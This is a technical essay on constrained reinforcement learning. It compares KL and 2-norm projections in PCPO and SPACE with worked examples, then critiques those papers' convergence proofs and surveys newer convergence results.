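Multiplying the KL correction by $M$ to return to the old parameters gives $F^{-1}c$, the same direction as before. The 2-norm correction has the direction $M^{\top}c$, which becomes $MM^{\top}c$ in the old parameters, and this generally differs from the original direction $c$.

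Even a change of units can do this. If a car's speed enters the network in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the weights on it must be 3.6 times smaller to produce the same behaviour. The 2-norm correction then changes the effect of these weights, relative to that of the other weights, about 13 times as much as before.

The KL projection's invariance holds only for small steps. Over larger steps, a nonlinear change of parameters is no longer close to linear, and the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate. In *Natural Temporal Difference Learning*, Dabney and Thomas use the same invariance to correct for poorly conditioned representations when learning value functions.

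### The worked example with the 2-norm

The two-parameter example used earlier for SPACE's three steps has $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, $g=(2,4)$, $c=(1,1)$, $a=(0,-4)$, $\delta=0.04$, $d=-0.1$ and $b=0.5$. The reward step does not involve $L$, so it still ends at $(0.2,\,0.1)$. The baseline step also still ends at $(0.2,\,0.125)$, because $a$ lies along one axis and $F$ is diagonal.

The two projections give different results at the cost step. The predicted cost is 0.225 over the limit and $c^{\top}c=2$, so the 2-norm correction subtracts $0.225/2=0.1125$ from each parameter. The update ends at $(0.0875,\,0.0125)$, on the cost limit. These figures come from true sequential projection for both distances.

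| | KL | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| End point | (0.02, 0.08) | (0.0875, 0.0125) |
| Predicted reward gain | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| Divergence minus $h_D$ | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Cost correction, Euclidean length | 0.186 | 0.159 |
| Cost correction, approximate KL divergence | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Each cost correction is the shorter of the two by its own distance measure. The second parameter brings twice as much reward per unit as the first and adds the same cost, so lowering the first gets back to the cost limit with less loss of reward. The KL correction mostly lowers the first parameter, while the 2-norm correction lowers both equally. The reward and baseline steps together lower the predicted divergence by 0.5. The 2-norm cost step then undoes 90% of that reduction, compared with 36% for the KL step.

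Rescaling the second parameter so that $\phi_2=2\theta_2$ turns $F$ into the identity matrix. The 2-norm projection then gives the same result as the KL projection, $(0.02,\,0.08)$ in the original parameters, although the policy and the task have not changed.

The 2-norm projection can gain more reward than the KL projection in a single update. Suppose the earlier steering-and-throttle policy, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, $g=(1,1)$, $c=(10,\,0.5)$ and $\delta=0.005$, starts exactly on the cost limit. With no baseline step, the predicted gain is 0.094 with the 2-norm projection and 0.072 with the KL projection. But the 2-norm update has a KL divergence of 0.0062 from the current policy, which is outside the trust region, because it corrects the cost almost entirely through the steering, where a small change in the parameter causes a large change in behaviour. If the current policy is within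 the cost limit, the KL projection guarantees that the update stays inside the trust region, to second order, and that its predicted reward is no lower than the current policy's, while the 2-norm projection guarantees neither.

### Where each method stops

An update leaves the policy unchanged when the corrections exactly cancel the reward step. If only the cost correction is active, this means

$$s\,F^{-1}g=\lambda_C L^{-1}c.$$

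Multiplying both sides by $c^{\top}$ and substituting the formula for $\lambda_C$ gives $d=0$, so the policy is exactly on the cost limit. With $\alpha=\lambda_C/s$, which is positive, the stopping conditions are

$$\text{KL: } g=\alpha c,\qquad\qquad \text{2-norm: } F^{-1}g=\alpha c.$$

The KL condition is the KKT condition for maximising reward under a cost limit. When it holds, the reward and cost gradients are parallel, so to first order every change that raises reward also raises cost. The 2-norm condition is equivalent to $g=\alpha Fc$, which agrees with the KKT condition only if $Fc$ is a multiple of $c$.

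A small problem shows the consequences. Let $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ everywhere, the cost limit be $\theta_1+\theta_2\le 0$, so $c=(1,1)$, and the reward be $\theta_1+4\theta_2-1.5\,\theta_2^2$. The best permitted policy is $(-1,\,1)$, with reward 1.5. The table shows the effect of one small update, without the baseline step, at three points where $\theta_1+\theta_2=0$.

| Position | Reward | Gradient $g$ | KL update | 2-norm update |
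|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 4) | moves towards (−1, 1) | stands still |
| (−0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | (1, 2) | moves towards (−1, 1) | moves towards (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 1) | stands still | moves towards (0, 0) |

At the origin, $F^{-1}g=(1,1)$, so the reward step is perpendicular to the cost limit and the 2-norm projection returns the policy to the origin, even though moving along $(-1,1)$ would raise the reward by 3 per unit without changing the cost. If the policy starts at the optimum, $(-1,\,1)$, the 2-norm method moves it away, and with small steps it moves all the way back to the origin, losing the whole reward of 1.5.

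SPACE's baseline projection adds a term to these conditions. Yang and colleagues show that the KL version stops where $s\,g=\lambda_D a+\lambda_C c$ and the 2-norm version where $s\,F^{-1}g=\lambda_D a+\lambda_C c$. While the baseline correction is active, even the KL version generally stops short of the policy that would be best if the cost limit were the only constraint, because the baseline term offsets part of the reward gradient. Once the baseline region has grown enough to make the correction inactive, the conditions without that term apply.

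### An older problem in optimisation

The problem comes from combining a reward step that uses $F$ with a projection that does not. The 2-norm alone does not cause it, because an ordinary gradient step followed by a 2-norm projection also stops where $g=\alpha c$. Specialists in optimisation knew about this problem decades before PCPO.

*Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints* (Bertsekas, 1982) studies how to minimise a function of variables that cannot be negative. A simple method multiplies the gradient by a scaling matrix, takes a step, and sets any negative variables to zero, which is a Euclidean projection. With an unsuitable matrix, this method may fail to improve the objective at any step size. The middle row of the table above shows this kind of failure. To first order, the 2-norm update changes reward by $-0.25s$, so a smaller step loses less reward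 but never gains any.

Bertsekas solves this by restricting the scaling matrix so that it does not mix the variables that the gradient is pushing against their bounds with any other variables. The method then improves the objective for small enough steps, unless it is already at a critical point.

Gafni and Bertsekas (1984), in *Two-Metric Projection Methods for Constrained Optimization*, extended this approach to general convex sets. They mixed two measures of distance because a Euclidean projection can take very little computation, while scaling the gradient with second derivatives can make the method converge much faster. They split the gradient into a part that pushes against the constraints and a part that does not, and scaled only the second part.

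For a policy on a single cost limit, this suggests a fix for the 2-norm version of PCPO. Let $Pv=v-(c^{\top}v/c^{\top}c)\,c$, which removes the component of $v$ along $c$. When the reward gradient points over the limit, the update can follow $PF^{-1}Pg$ instead of projecting a step along $F^{-1}g$. This direction keeps the predicted cost constant and raises the predicted reward unless $Pg=0$, which is the KKT condition $g=\alpha c$. At the origin in the table, it points along $(-1,1)$. The fix avoids computing $F^{-1}c$ and adds only a few dot products. PCPO and SPACE do not include it.

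Thomas, Dabney and colleagues brought the problem into reinforcement learning in *Projected Natural Actor-Critic*. They prove that projecting a natural-gradient step with the same matrix that defines the natural gradient gives the same stopping points as ordinary projected gradient descent, and they call such a projection compatible. Their example minimises $x_1^2+0.01x_2^2-0.2x_1-0.1x_2$ subject to $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1+x_2 \le 1$. The compatible projection reaches the optimum at about $(0.059,\,0.941)$, where the objective is −0.0936. The Euclidean projection leads to $(0,1)$, where it is −0.0900. The difference is small here, but if the permitted set were only the line segment between these two points, the Euclidean version would end at the worst point in the set.

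Thomas and colleagues also simulated a human arm that a controller moves by electrically stimulating six muscles. Their safety constraints limited the controller's settings to reduce the forces on the upper arm bone. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes the same experiment, with ten runs of a million episodes for each method. The Euclidean projection led to a worse policy than the compatible projection. The runs were far longer than the methods needed to converge, so the difference was in the final policies rather than the speed of learning. But the constraints were exact and known in advance, so the test didn't include the errors that PCPO makes when it estimates a cost limit from samples.

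The advantage of a matched projection also has a geometric explanation. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses natural-gradient steps followed by a projection onto the policies that a model can represent. It defines the projection error as how much the projection increases the KL divergence from a comparison policy. An exact KL projection onto a convex set never increases this divergence for a comparison policy in the set. If the set contains the safe policies, the projection therefore cannot move the learner further from the best of them. At the origin in the table, a small reward step brings the policy closer to $(-1,\,1)$ as measured by $F$, but the 2-norm projection cancels this progress.

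### PCPO's toy problem

Yang and colleagues illustrate the different stopping points with a problem in which the 2-norm projection appears to do better. The task is to maximise $5x_1^2-x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le-1$, and the objective has no upper bound. They report that the KL version has stationary points at $(0.75,\,-1.75)$, $(0.25,\,-1.25)$ and $(-0.25,\,-0.75)$. Starting from $(0.5,\,-2)$, the KL version converges to a local optimum, while the 2-norm version diverges to infinity.

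The gradient of the objective is $(10x_1,\,-2x_2)$, and a stationary point of the KL version on the boundary needs its two components to be equal and positive:

| Point | Gradient | Meets the KKT condition | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, −1.75) | (7.5, 3.5) | no | −0.25 |
| (0.25, −1.25) | (2.5, 2.5) | yes | −1.25 |
| (−0.25, −0.75) | (−2.5, 1.5) | no | −0.25 |

Only the middle point qualifies, for any positive definite matrix $F$. It is also the worst point on the boundary, since substituting $x_2=-1-x_1$ turns the objective into $4x_1^2-2x_1-1$, which has its minimum at $x_1=0.25$. An exact KL update with a small step would move away from this point after the slightest disturbance, so it is not a local optimum of the maximisation problem.

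Yang and colleagues also report that the 2-norm version has no stationary points on the boundary, but this depends on $F$, which they do not give. If $F$ is the identity matrix, the two projections are the same and both have a stationary point at $(0.25,\,-1.25)$. If $F=\mathrm{diag}(5,1)$, the 2-norm version has none. The example is therefore poor evidence that the 2-norm avoids bad solutions. Yang and colleagues also caution that the 2-norm does not always find a better solution.

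### When the Fisher matrix is hard to invert

The practical argument for the 2-norm projection is that it uses $c$ directly, whereas the KL projection needs $F^{-1}c$ and, in SPACE, $F^{-1}a$ as well. The conjugate gradient method approximates these vectors, and its accuracy depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $F$ to the smallest. When $\kappa$ is large, some parameter changes affect behaviour far more than others.

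The standard bound on the relative error after $n$ iterations, measured with $F$, is $2\big((\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)\big)^n$. For $\kappa=100$, the bound is 27% after ten iterations and 3.6% after twenty. For $\kappa=10{,}000$, it is still above 100% after twenty. Twenty iterations worked better than ten in PCPO's grid task because $F$ was ill-conditioned.

The update can still meet the linearised limit when the correction direction is inaccurate. Let $v$ be the approximation to $F^{-1}c$. If the code computes the predicted excess from the step it has taken, divides it by $c^{\top}v$, and subtracts that multiple of $v$, it removes exactly this excess. The error in $v$ makes the correction longer than necessary, which reduces reward and makes the linear approximation less reliable. If the code instead estimates the excess or the denominator from other approximate products, the update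 can also miss the linearised limit.

Starting from zero, one iteration of conjugate gradients returns a multiple of $c$, which gives the 2-norm projection. More iterations bring the direction closer to that of the KL projection. Stopping early is therefore a compromise between the two projections, though the grid result shows that a compromise can perform worse than a more accurate KL direction.

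Sampling noise is a separate problem, and more iterations do not solve it. Let $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.0001)$, so that the second parameter barely affects behaviour, and let the true cost gradient be $(1,\,0)$. Suppose that noise makes the estimate $(1,\,0.01)$ and that the policy is 0.1 over the limit. Exact inversion gives $F^{-1}c=(1,\,100)$, and the KL correction subtracts $(0.05,\,5)$. Half of the expected cost reduction comes from changing the second parameter, which has no effect on the true cost, so the policy stays 0.05 over the limit. The 2-norm correction subtracts about $(0.1,\,0.001)$ and removes almost all of the excess.

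The noise matters more when the batch is small relative to the network. If time steps are independent and the noise is the same throughout, it increases $c^{\top}F^{-1}c$ on average by an amount proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of time steps. Because $c^{\top}F^{-1}c$ is the denominator of the KL projection's cost correction, inflating it makes the correction too weak. Noise also inflates $c^{\top}c$, the denominator for the 2-norm projection, but usually by a smaller proportion when cost depends mainly on parameters that strongly affect behaviour.

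Damping reduces both problems. It replaces $F$ with $F+\varepsilon I$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, which lowers the condition number. The reward step and all the projections should use the same damped matrix, so that it cancels from both sides and the stopping condition is still $g=\alpha c$. If only the projections use it, the mismatch returns in a milder form.

The choice matters less when $F$ is well-conditioned. If all its eigenvalues are equal, the two corrections are identical. The largest possible angle between them is $\arccos\big(2\sqrt\kappa/(\kappa+1)\big)$, which is 37 degrees for $\kappa=4$ and 79 degrees for $\kappa=100$. The 2-norm is therefore most attractive computationally when $F$ is ill-conditioned, which is also when it can lead to the most misleading stopping point.

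Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the projection by examining the singular values of $F$. Their rule for the 2-norm sets an upper limit on $\kappa$, but this limit does not follow from their proof, in which they equate the largest singular value of $F^{-1}$ with the smallest singular value of $F$ instead of its reciprocal.

### What the experiments found

Both papers compare the projections on the gather, circle and traffic tasks. The second column of the table shows the batch size divided by the approximate number of network parameters, calculated from the layer sizes.

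| Task | Time steps per parameter | PCPO | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-gather | 18 | KL: more reward, fewer violations | KL: 25% more reward, same cost satisfaction |
| Point-circle | 18 | KL: steadier reward, fewer violations | KL: more reward |
| Ant-gather | 22 | KL: steadier reward; 2-norm: fewer violations | KL: more reward |
| Ant-circle | 22 | KL: steadier reward; 2-norm: fewer violations, more reward late in training | KL: more reward |
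| Grid | 3.5 | 2-norm: fewer violations | 2-norm: better cost satisfaction, less reward |
| Bottleneck | 2.8 | 2-norm: fewer violations | 2-norm: better cost satisfaction, more reward |

In the PCPO experiments, Yang and colleagues found that reward improved more steadily with the KL projection in every task. They attribute the fluctuations under the 2-norm projection to its cost correction, which does not use the Fisher matrix and so is not aligned with the reward step. They suggest that the KL projection violates the constraints more because the Fisher matrix is hard to estimate for policies with many parameters.

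The number of time steps per parameter partly fits this explanation. The two traffic tasks have by far the fewest, and the 2-norm satisfied the cost limit better on them in both papers. But those tasks also have a cost limit of zero and different simulators, so the batch size may not be the cause. The ant tasks do not fit, because the 2-norm had fewer violations on them in PCPO despite the large batches.

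The racing game is another exception. SPACE used the KL projection there, with 10,000 time steps per update as in the grid task, even though the policy was a convolutional network that took images as input. Yang and colleagues report the better of the two projections for each task, so the KL projection must have done at least as well as the 2-norm projection.

The papers' results on ant-circle conflict. With PCPO, the 2-norm projection gave more reward at around update 2,250, whereas with SPACE the KL projection gave more. The cost limit was 10 for PCPO and 5 for SPACE, and SPACE also used a baseline policy, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the projection.

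In another PCPO test, Yang and colleagues tightened the constraint in the point-agent tasks by setting the cost limit to zero and making the safe area smaller. Under the 2-norm projection, cost varied widely in point-circle, and the policy settled at a poor local optimum in point-gather. Only the KL version satisfied the constraint with the highest reward. The stopping condition would predict a poor final policy under the 2-norm, but the test did not check whether $F^{-1}g$ was parallel to $c$ at the end.

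### How to choose for a new task

If training runs are cheap, the simplest approach is to try both projections with several random seeds, then repeat the better one with new seeds. Reusing the original results would slightly flatter it, because luck may have helped it win. A single run in the racing game takes almost a week, so for tasks of that size it makes more sense to start with the KL projection and check whether it is working:

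1. Use the same matrix for the reward step and both projections, including any damping. Compute each correction from the step the update has actually taken.
2. On a few early batches, compare $Fv$ with $c$, where $v$ is the conjugate-gradient estimate of $F^{-1}c$. If the difference is longer than about a tenth of $c$, increase the number of iterations or the damping. The one-tenth threshold is only a rule of thumb.
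3. Split a large batch in half and compute $v$ from each half. If the two directions differ greatly, use larger batches or more damping, since extra iterations will not remove the noise.
4. Compare the predicted cost of each update with the cost measured in the next batch. If the measured cost is repeatedly higher and larger batches are too expensive, switch to the 2-norm projection.
5. If reward levels off under the 2-norm, save the policy and continue from it with the KL projection, using the largest affordable batches. If reward then rises while cost stays within the limit, the 2-norm had stopped too early.

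## What the convergence proofs establish

Theorem 5.1 of the SPACE paper states that SPACE reaches an approximately stationary policy within $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ updates, with either the KL or the 2-norm projection. The proof is sound for a single KL projection onto a fixed convex set, but it doesn't extend to the two projections that SPACE performs in sequence. With the 2-norm projection, the policy can lose reward whatever the step size, or it can cycle.

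### The theorem

Let $\mathcal C_1$ be the set of parameters that meet the cost limit and $\mathcal C_2$ the baseline region. With the KL projection, Yang and colleagues call a policy $\theta^*$ in both sets an $\epsilon$-first-order stationary point if

$$g(\theta^*)^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in }\mathcal C_1\cap\mathcal C_2.$$

This condition means that moving to any other permitted policy would increase the linear approximation of reward by at most $\epsilon$. A policy can meet it and still be far from the best one. In PCPO's toy problem, $(0.25,\,-1.25)$ meets the condition with $\epsilon=0$ but is the worst point on the boundary.

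The theorem makes three assumptions about the reward and the sets:

- The reward is smooth: its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance in $\theta$.
- The gradient is never longer than $G$.
- Both sets are fixed, convex and compact (closed and bounded), they overlap, and neither is wider than $W$.

The paper writes $L$ for $\ell$ and $H$ for $W$. Under the KL projection, it claims that some step size $s$ makes every update before the stationary point raise reward by at least

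$$\frac{\ell\,\epsilon^2}{2\,\big(G+W\sigma_{\max}/s\big)^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $F$. Reward on a bounded set can only rise so far, so if every update adds at least a fixed multiple of $\epsilon^2$, the number of updates is at most of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving $\epsilon$ then multiplies the bound by four.

Yang and colleagues take the formula as support for starting with a small $h_D$, because a smaller $W$ gives a larger guaranteed gain. But the formula is only a lower bound on the gain, and a smaller region may also limit the reward the policy can reach.

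### The assumptions in practice

SPACE replaces the set of safe policies, which may not be convex, with a half-space that is convex but unbounded and changes with every update. The baseline region also changes, because $h_D$ grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that bounded width is too strong an assumption for the sets in practice.

When the baseline region grows, it still contains every policy in the old region, so each update can still start from a permitted policy, although the guaranteed gain shrinks as $W$ grows. The changing cost constraint is a more serious problem. If the linear approximation was slightly wrong, the new policy starts the next update over the cost limit, and correcting this may reduce reward.

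The theorem also uses exact gradients, whereas SPACE estimates them from samples. The theorem assumes that the two sets overlap, which the proof of Lemma 4.1 does not establish. The theorem's proof also requires the policy to start in at least one of the sets, but an untrained policy may be over the cost limit and far from the baseline.

### A single KL projection

The proof is easiest to follow with only one convex set $\mathcal C$, as in PCPO. Let the current policy $\theta_k$ be in the set, and let $\Delta=\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k$ be the whole update. As in the proof of the per-update bounds, the triangle formed by the current, intermediate and final policies has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $\theta_{k+1}$, measured with $F$. In symbols,

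$$\big(sF^{-1}g-\Delta\big)^{\top}F\,(-\Delta)\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g^{\top}\Delta\ge\frac1s\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta.$$

The matrix $F$ cancels $F^{-1}$ in the reward step, which leaves the predicted change in reward, $g^{\top}\Delta$, on the left. It can't be negative. Smoothness then limits how far the true reward can fall short of the prediction:

$$J_R(\theta_{k+1})\ge J_R(\theta_k)+g^{\top}\Delta-\frac{\ell}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

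If $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $F$, the step size $s=\sigma_{\min}/\ell$ makes $g^{\top}\Delta$ at least $\ell\|\Delta\|^2$, so reward rises by at least $\tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$. The same triangle argument, applied to the other policies in the set, shows that $\|\Delta\|$ is at least $\epsilon/(G+W\sigma_{\max}/s)$ until the policy is $\epsilon$-stationary. Together these steps limit the number of updates to

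$$\frac{2\,\big(J_R^{\max}-J_R(\theta_0)\big)\,\big(G+\kappa\,\ell\,W\big)^2}{\ell\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $J_R^{\max}$ is the highest reward in the set and $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, with both singular values bounded across all updates.

The KL version of PCPO can have a convergence guarantee of the claimed order, given a fixed convex set and exact gradients, but the number of updates it allows for depends on the constants. If $\epsilon=0.1$ and all the other constants, including the possible gain in reward, are 1, the limit is 800 updates. With $\kappa=100$, it is about two million, whereas a racing-game run used 600. Yang and colleagues conclude that the singular values of $F$ have a negligible effect under the KL projection, because their step size is proportional to $\sigma_{\max}$. With one projection, however, their step size can be anywhere from $\sigma_{\min}/\ell$ to $\sigma_{\max}/\ell$,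 depending on the direction of the update.

The implemented step size is different again. SPACE and PCPO fix the trust region $\delta$, so every reward step has the same KL length, even when the gradient is almost zero. For the reward $-\theta^2/2$ with $F=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, each step has length 0.0141, so a policy starting at $\theta=0.01$ alternates between 0.01 and $-0.0041$ forever. The error is small, but reaching an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$ inside the permitted set requires shrinking $\delta$.

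### Two projections in sequence

For SPACE, the proof has to absorb any reward lost in the second projection. Let $\Delta$ now be the move made by the reward step and the first projection, $e$ the move made by the second projection, and $g'$ the reward gradient between the two. The proof sets the step size to

$$s=\frac{\Delta^{\top}F\Delta}{\ell\|\Delta\|^2-g'^{\top}e+\frac{\ell}{2}\|e\|^2}.$$

But $\Delta$ and $e$ depend on $s$, so this is an equation in $s$, and the proof does not show that it has a positive solution. It also gives no lower bound on $s$, so the guaranteed gain per update could shrink towards zero.

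An example with three parameters has no positive solution. Let $F=I$, which makes the KL and 2-norm projections the same, and let the reward be linear with $g=(1,\,0,\,0.2)$. The policy is on the edge of both constraints, with $a=(2,\,-1,\,0)$ and $c=(2,\,1,\,0)$. Cutting the sets off far away makes them compact without affecting the update. The table gives positions relative to the current policy, in multiples of $s$.

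| Point | Position | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| After the reward step | (1, 0, 0.2) | 1.04 |
| After the baseline step | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.24 |
| After the cost step | (−0.12, 0.24, 0.2) | −0.08 |
| Published shortcut | (−0.6, 0, 0.2) | −0.56 |
| Joint projection onto both sets | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.04 |

The current policy is not stationary, because raising the third parameter would increase reward without affecting cost or divergence. Yet the full update lowers reward for every positive $s$. The two corrections together reduce the first parameter by 1.12, which is more than the reward step raised it. The proof's equation for the step size has only a negative solution, about $-0.26/\ell$. Reversing the order of the projections lowers reward by the same amount, and the published shortcut, which the theorem does not analyse, lowers it by seven times as much.

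This disproves the claim that every update can raise reward, but not the claim that SPACE eventually improves reward. If the updates continue with true sequential projection, reward falls twice, then rises, and passes its starting value on the fifth update.

A joint projection avoids the problem. It finds the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, so the single-projection proof applies with $\mathcal C=\mathcal C_1\cap\mathcal C_2$. In the example, this means solving $5\lambda_D+3\lambda_C=2s$ and $3\lambda_D+5\lambda_C=2s$, which gives $s/4$ for both corrections. The KL version of SPACE already computes the vectors $F^{-1}a$ and $F^{-1}c$ that this needs. Repeating the separate projections would not help in the example, because the point after the cost step already satisfies both constraints. If the two sets don't overlap, a joint projection has no solution, and the implementation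 has to fall back on separate projections, with the projection onto the cost limit last.

The proof also uses a different order of projections from SPACE, which always projects onto the cost limit last. The proof's triangle argument requires the current policy to be in the set that is projected onto first. An update that starts in the baseline region therefore projects onto that region and then onto the cost limit. The next update starts within the cost limit, so it projects in the reverse order and ends in the baseline region. Even with this alternating order, the proof guarantees only that each policy is in one of the two sets, although a stationary point has to be in both.

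### Why the 2-norm claim fails

The 2-norm claim fails with just one constraint. In the earlier example with $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and $c=(1,1)$, suppose the policy is on the cost limit and $g=(1,2)$. The reward step is $s\,(1,\,0.5)$, and the 2-norm projection then subtracts $0.75s$ from each parameter. The combined step lowers the predicted reward by $0.25s$, so a linear reward falls at every positive step size. With the cost projection first, the theorem's equation for $s$ again has only a negative solution, $-2/\ell$.

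The KL projection can't do this with one constraint. For a policy on the limit whose reward step would go over it, the predicted changes in reward are

$$\text{KL: } s\left[g^{\top}F^{-1}g-\frac{(c^{\top}F^{-1}g)^2}{c^{\top}F^{-1}c}\right],\qquad \text{2-norm: } s\left[g^{\top}F^{-1}g-\frac{(c^{\top}F^{-1}g)(c^{\top}g)}{c^{\top}c}\right].$$

With the inner product defined by $F^{-1}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(c^{\top}F^{-1}g)^2\le(c^{\top}F^{-1}c)(g^{\top}F^{-1}g)$. The KL expression is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $g$ and $c$ are parallel. In the example it is $s(2-1.8)=0.2s$. The inequality does not apply to the 2-norm expression, which mixes products taken with and without $F^{-1}$, and in the example that expression is $s(2-2.25)=-0.25s$.

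A method that loses reward might still converge to a stopping point of its own, but the 2-norm version need not do even that. Suppose that the cost limit is $\theta_3\le0$, so $c=(0,0,1)$, and let

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\0&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_R=-\theta_1\theta_2+2\theta_2\theta_3+10\,(\theta_3-\theta_1).$$

On the constraint limit, the reward step is $s\,(\theta_2,\,-\theta_1,\,3\theta_2+10)$. Near the origin its last component is positive, and the projection removes it. The remaining step, $s\,(\theta_2,\,-\theta_1,\,0)$, is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the policy. Starting from $(1,0,0)$ with small steps, the policy circles the origin while reward rises from −10 to about 10 and falls back. Its distance from the origin never shrinks, so it never approaches the stopping point at the origin. Restricting the policy to a ball around the origin, to make the set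 bounded, only leaves it circling just inside the ball's edge. The KL update raises the predicted reward at every point on this circle.

The paper also gives two versions of the 2-norm stationarity condition. The main text multiplies the gradient by $F$, while the proof multiplies it by $F^{-1}$, which matches the algorithm's stopping condition. In the earlier example, the 2-norm update stops at the point where $g=(1,4)$. This point does not satisfy the main text's condition, because $Fg=(1,16)$ is not parallel to $c=(1,1)$.

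### PCPO's descent bounds

Theorem 4.1 of the PCPO paper makes a more modest claim about a single update that starts within the cost limit. Its KL bound, written in terms of reward, is

$$J_R(\theta_{k+1})\ge J_R(\theta_k)+\Delta^{\top}\Big(\frac1sF-\frac{\ell}{2}I\Big)\Delta.$$

This follows directly from the triangle argument and smoothness, and it guarantees a gain when $\sigma_{\min}>\ell s/2$, unless the policy stays where it is.

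For the 2-norm projection, Yang and colleagues assume that $\sigma_{\max}\le1$ and replace the matrix in brackets with the number $1/s-\ell/2$. The triangle argument gives $g^{\top}F^{-1}\Delta\ge\|\Delta\|^2/s$, so the proof still needs $g^{\top}\Delta\ge g^{\top}F^{-1}\Delta$. With $F=\tfrac12I$, the right-hand side of this last inequality is $2g^{\top}\Delta$, so the inequality fails whenever the update is predicted to raise reward.

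A one-parameter example is enough to check this. The reward is $-\theta^2/2$, so $\ell=1$, and no constraint is active. At $\theta=1$ the gradient is −1, and with $F=\tfrac12$ and $s=\tfrac12$ the update moves the policy to $\theta=0$, where the reward is 0. The bound requires the reward to rise by at least $(2-\tfrac12)\times1=1.5$, from −0.5 to at least 1, but this reward is never above zero.

The bound can also have the wrong sign. Dividing the earlier matrix by four gives $F=\mathrm{diag}(0.25,\,1)$, which satisfies the assumption. With $g=(1,2)$ and $c=(1,1)$, the update is now $s\,(1,-1)$ and reward falls by $s$, but according to the theorem, reward should rise for any $s$ below $2/\ell$.

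The limit on the condition number $\kappa$ comes from this requirement that $s<2/\ell$. Substituting PCPO's step size turns it into $g^{\top}F^{-1}g>\ell^2\delta/2$. The left-hand side is at most $\|g\|^2/\sigma_{\min}$, but the proof uses $\sigma_{\min}\|g\|^2$, which leads to $\kappa<2\|g\|^2/(\ell^2\delta)$. For example, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, $g=(0,1)$, $\ell=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the step size is 0.1, well below the limit of 2, but the condition number is 100 and the formula requires it to be below 4. Since a small $\sigma_{\min}$ can only shorten the step, the requirement puts no upper limit on $\kappa$. Of the paper's two rules for choosing a projection from the singular values, only the KL rule, $\sigma_{\min}>\ell s/2$, has a valid proof, and applying it requires an estimate of $\ell$.

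Neither paper appears to have a published erratum, and later trust-region work has not filled the gap. Agnihotri and colleagues use a similar projection inequality for ACPO, but their main guarantee also concerns a single update.

### Newer convergence results

*A study on two-metric projection methods* (Wu and Xie, 2024) proves a convergence guarantee for Bertsekas's method, a repaired 2-norm method, on non-convex objectives whose variables cannot be negative. The method takes at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ iterations, because some steps may have to be very short. Scaling down the movement of variables near their bounds improves this to $1/\epsilon^2$, the best possible order for methods of this kind. Rotating the parameters turns a single linear cost limit into a bound on one variable, so the result also covers a linear limit that stays fixed, but not one that changes with every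 update.

Other recent results concern primal-dual methods, which replace projection with an adjustable penalty on cost. Belouadah and colleagues show that CSPO approaches an approximate KKT point at a rate of order $1/\epsilon^6$. They assume smoothness, bounded gradients and costs, a cap on the penalty multiplier, and at least one policy that keeps cost strictly below the limit, but they don't need a convex set of safe policies. The rate is much slower, since halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64. The KKT point is also for CSPO's approximate problem around the current policy, not for the original one.

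Two further results concern convergence to the best permitted policy instead of a stationary one. Older guarantees for primal-dual methods usually apply to a mixture, which picks at random from all the policies that training produced. A mixture can meet the limit on average even if many of its policies exceed it. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the final policy itself converges for C-PG, a primal-dual method that adds a regularising term to the objective.

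Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and within $\epsilon$ of satisfying every limit. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not require that training can start in any state. Their method adds an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy unique for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the constraints), and takes $K$ policy steps between multiplier updates. If the initial policy is good enough, the number of policy-gradient evaluations is of order $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 for $K=1$ and 2.75 for $K=2$, and it approaches 2 as $K$ grows.

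| Method | What it reaches | Order of the bound | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO, KL projection, small $s$ | stationary point | $1/\epsilon^2$ | fixed convex set, exact gradients |
| CSPO | KKT point of an approximate problem | $1/\epsilon^6$ | smoothness, a strictly safe policy |
| Lu and colleagues, $K=1$ | near-best policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | finite states and actions, or log-linear policies |

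The rates are not directly comparable because $\epsilon$ measures something different in each row. Log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, are also much simpler than the neural networks in SPACE's experiments.

Lu and colleagues' method has no baseline policy, but it could probably accommodate one. $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_B)$ equals the entropy of $\pi$ plus the average of $\log\pi_B(a\mid s)$ over the learner's actions, so replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of the same weight $\tau$ is equivalent to adding $\tau\log\pi_B(a\mid s)$ to the reward. This extra reward is bounded if the baseline gives every action at least some minimum positive probability, so the convergence argument should carry over with different constants. A smaller target error requires a smaller $\tau$, which would also reduce the influence of a sub-optimal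 baseline.

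## Testing whether the baseline policy helped

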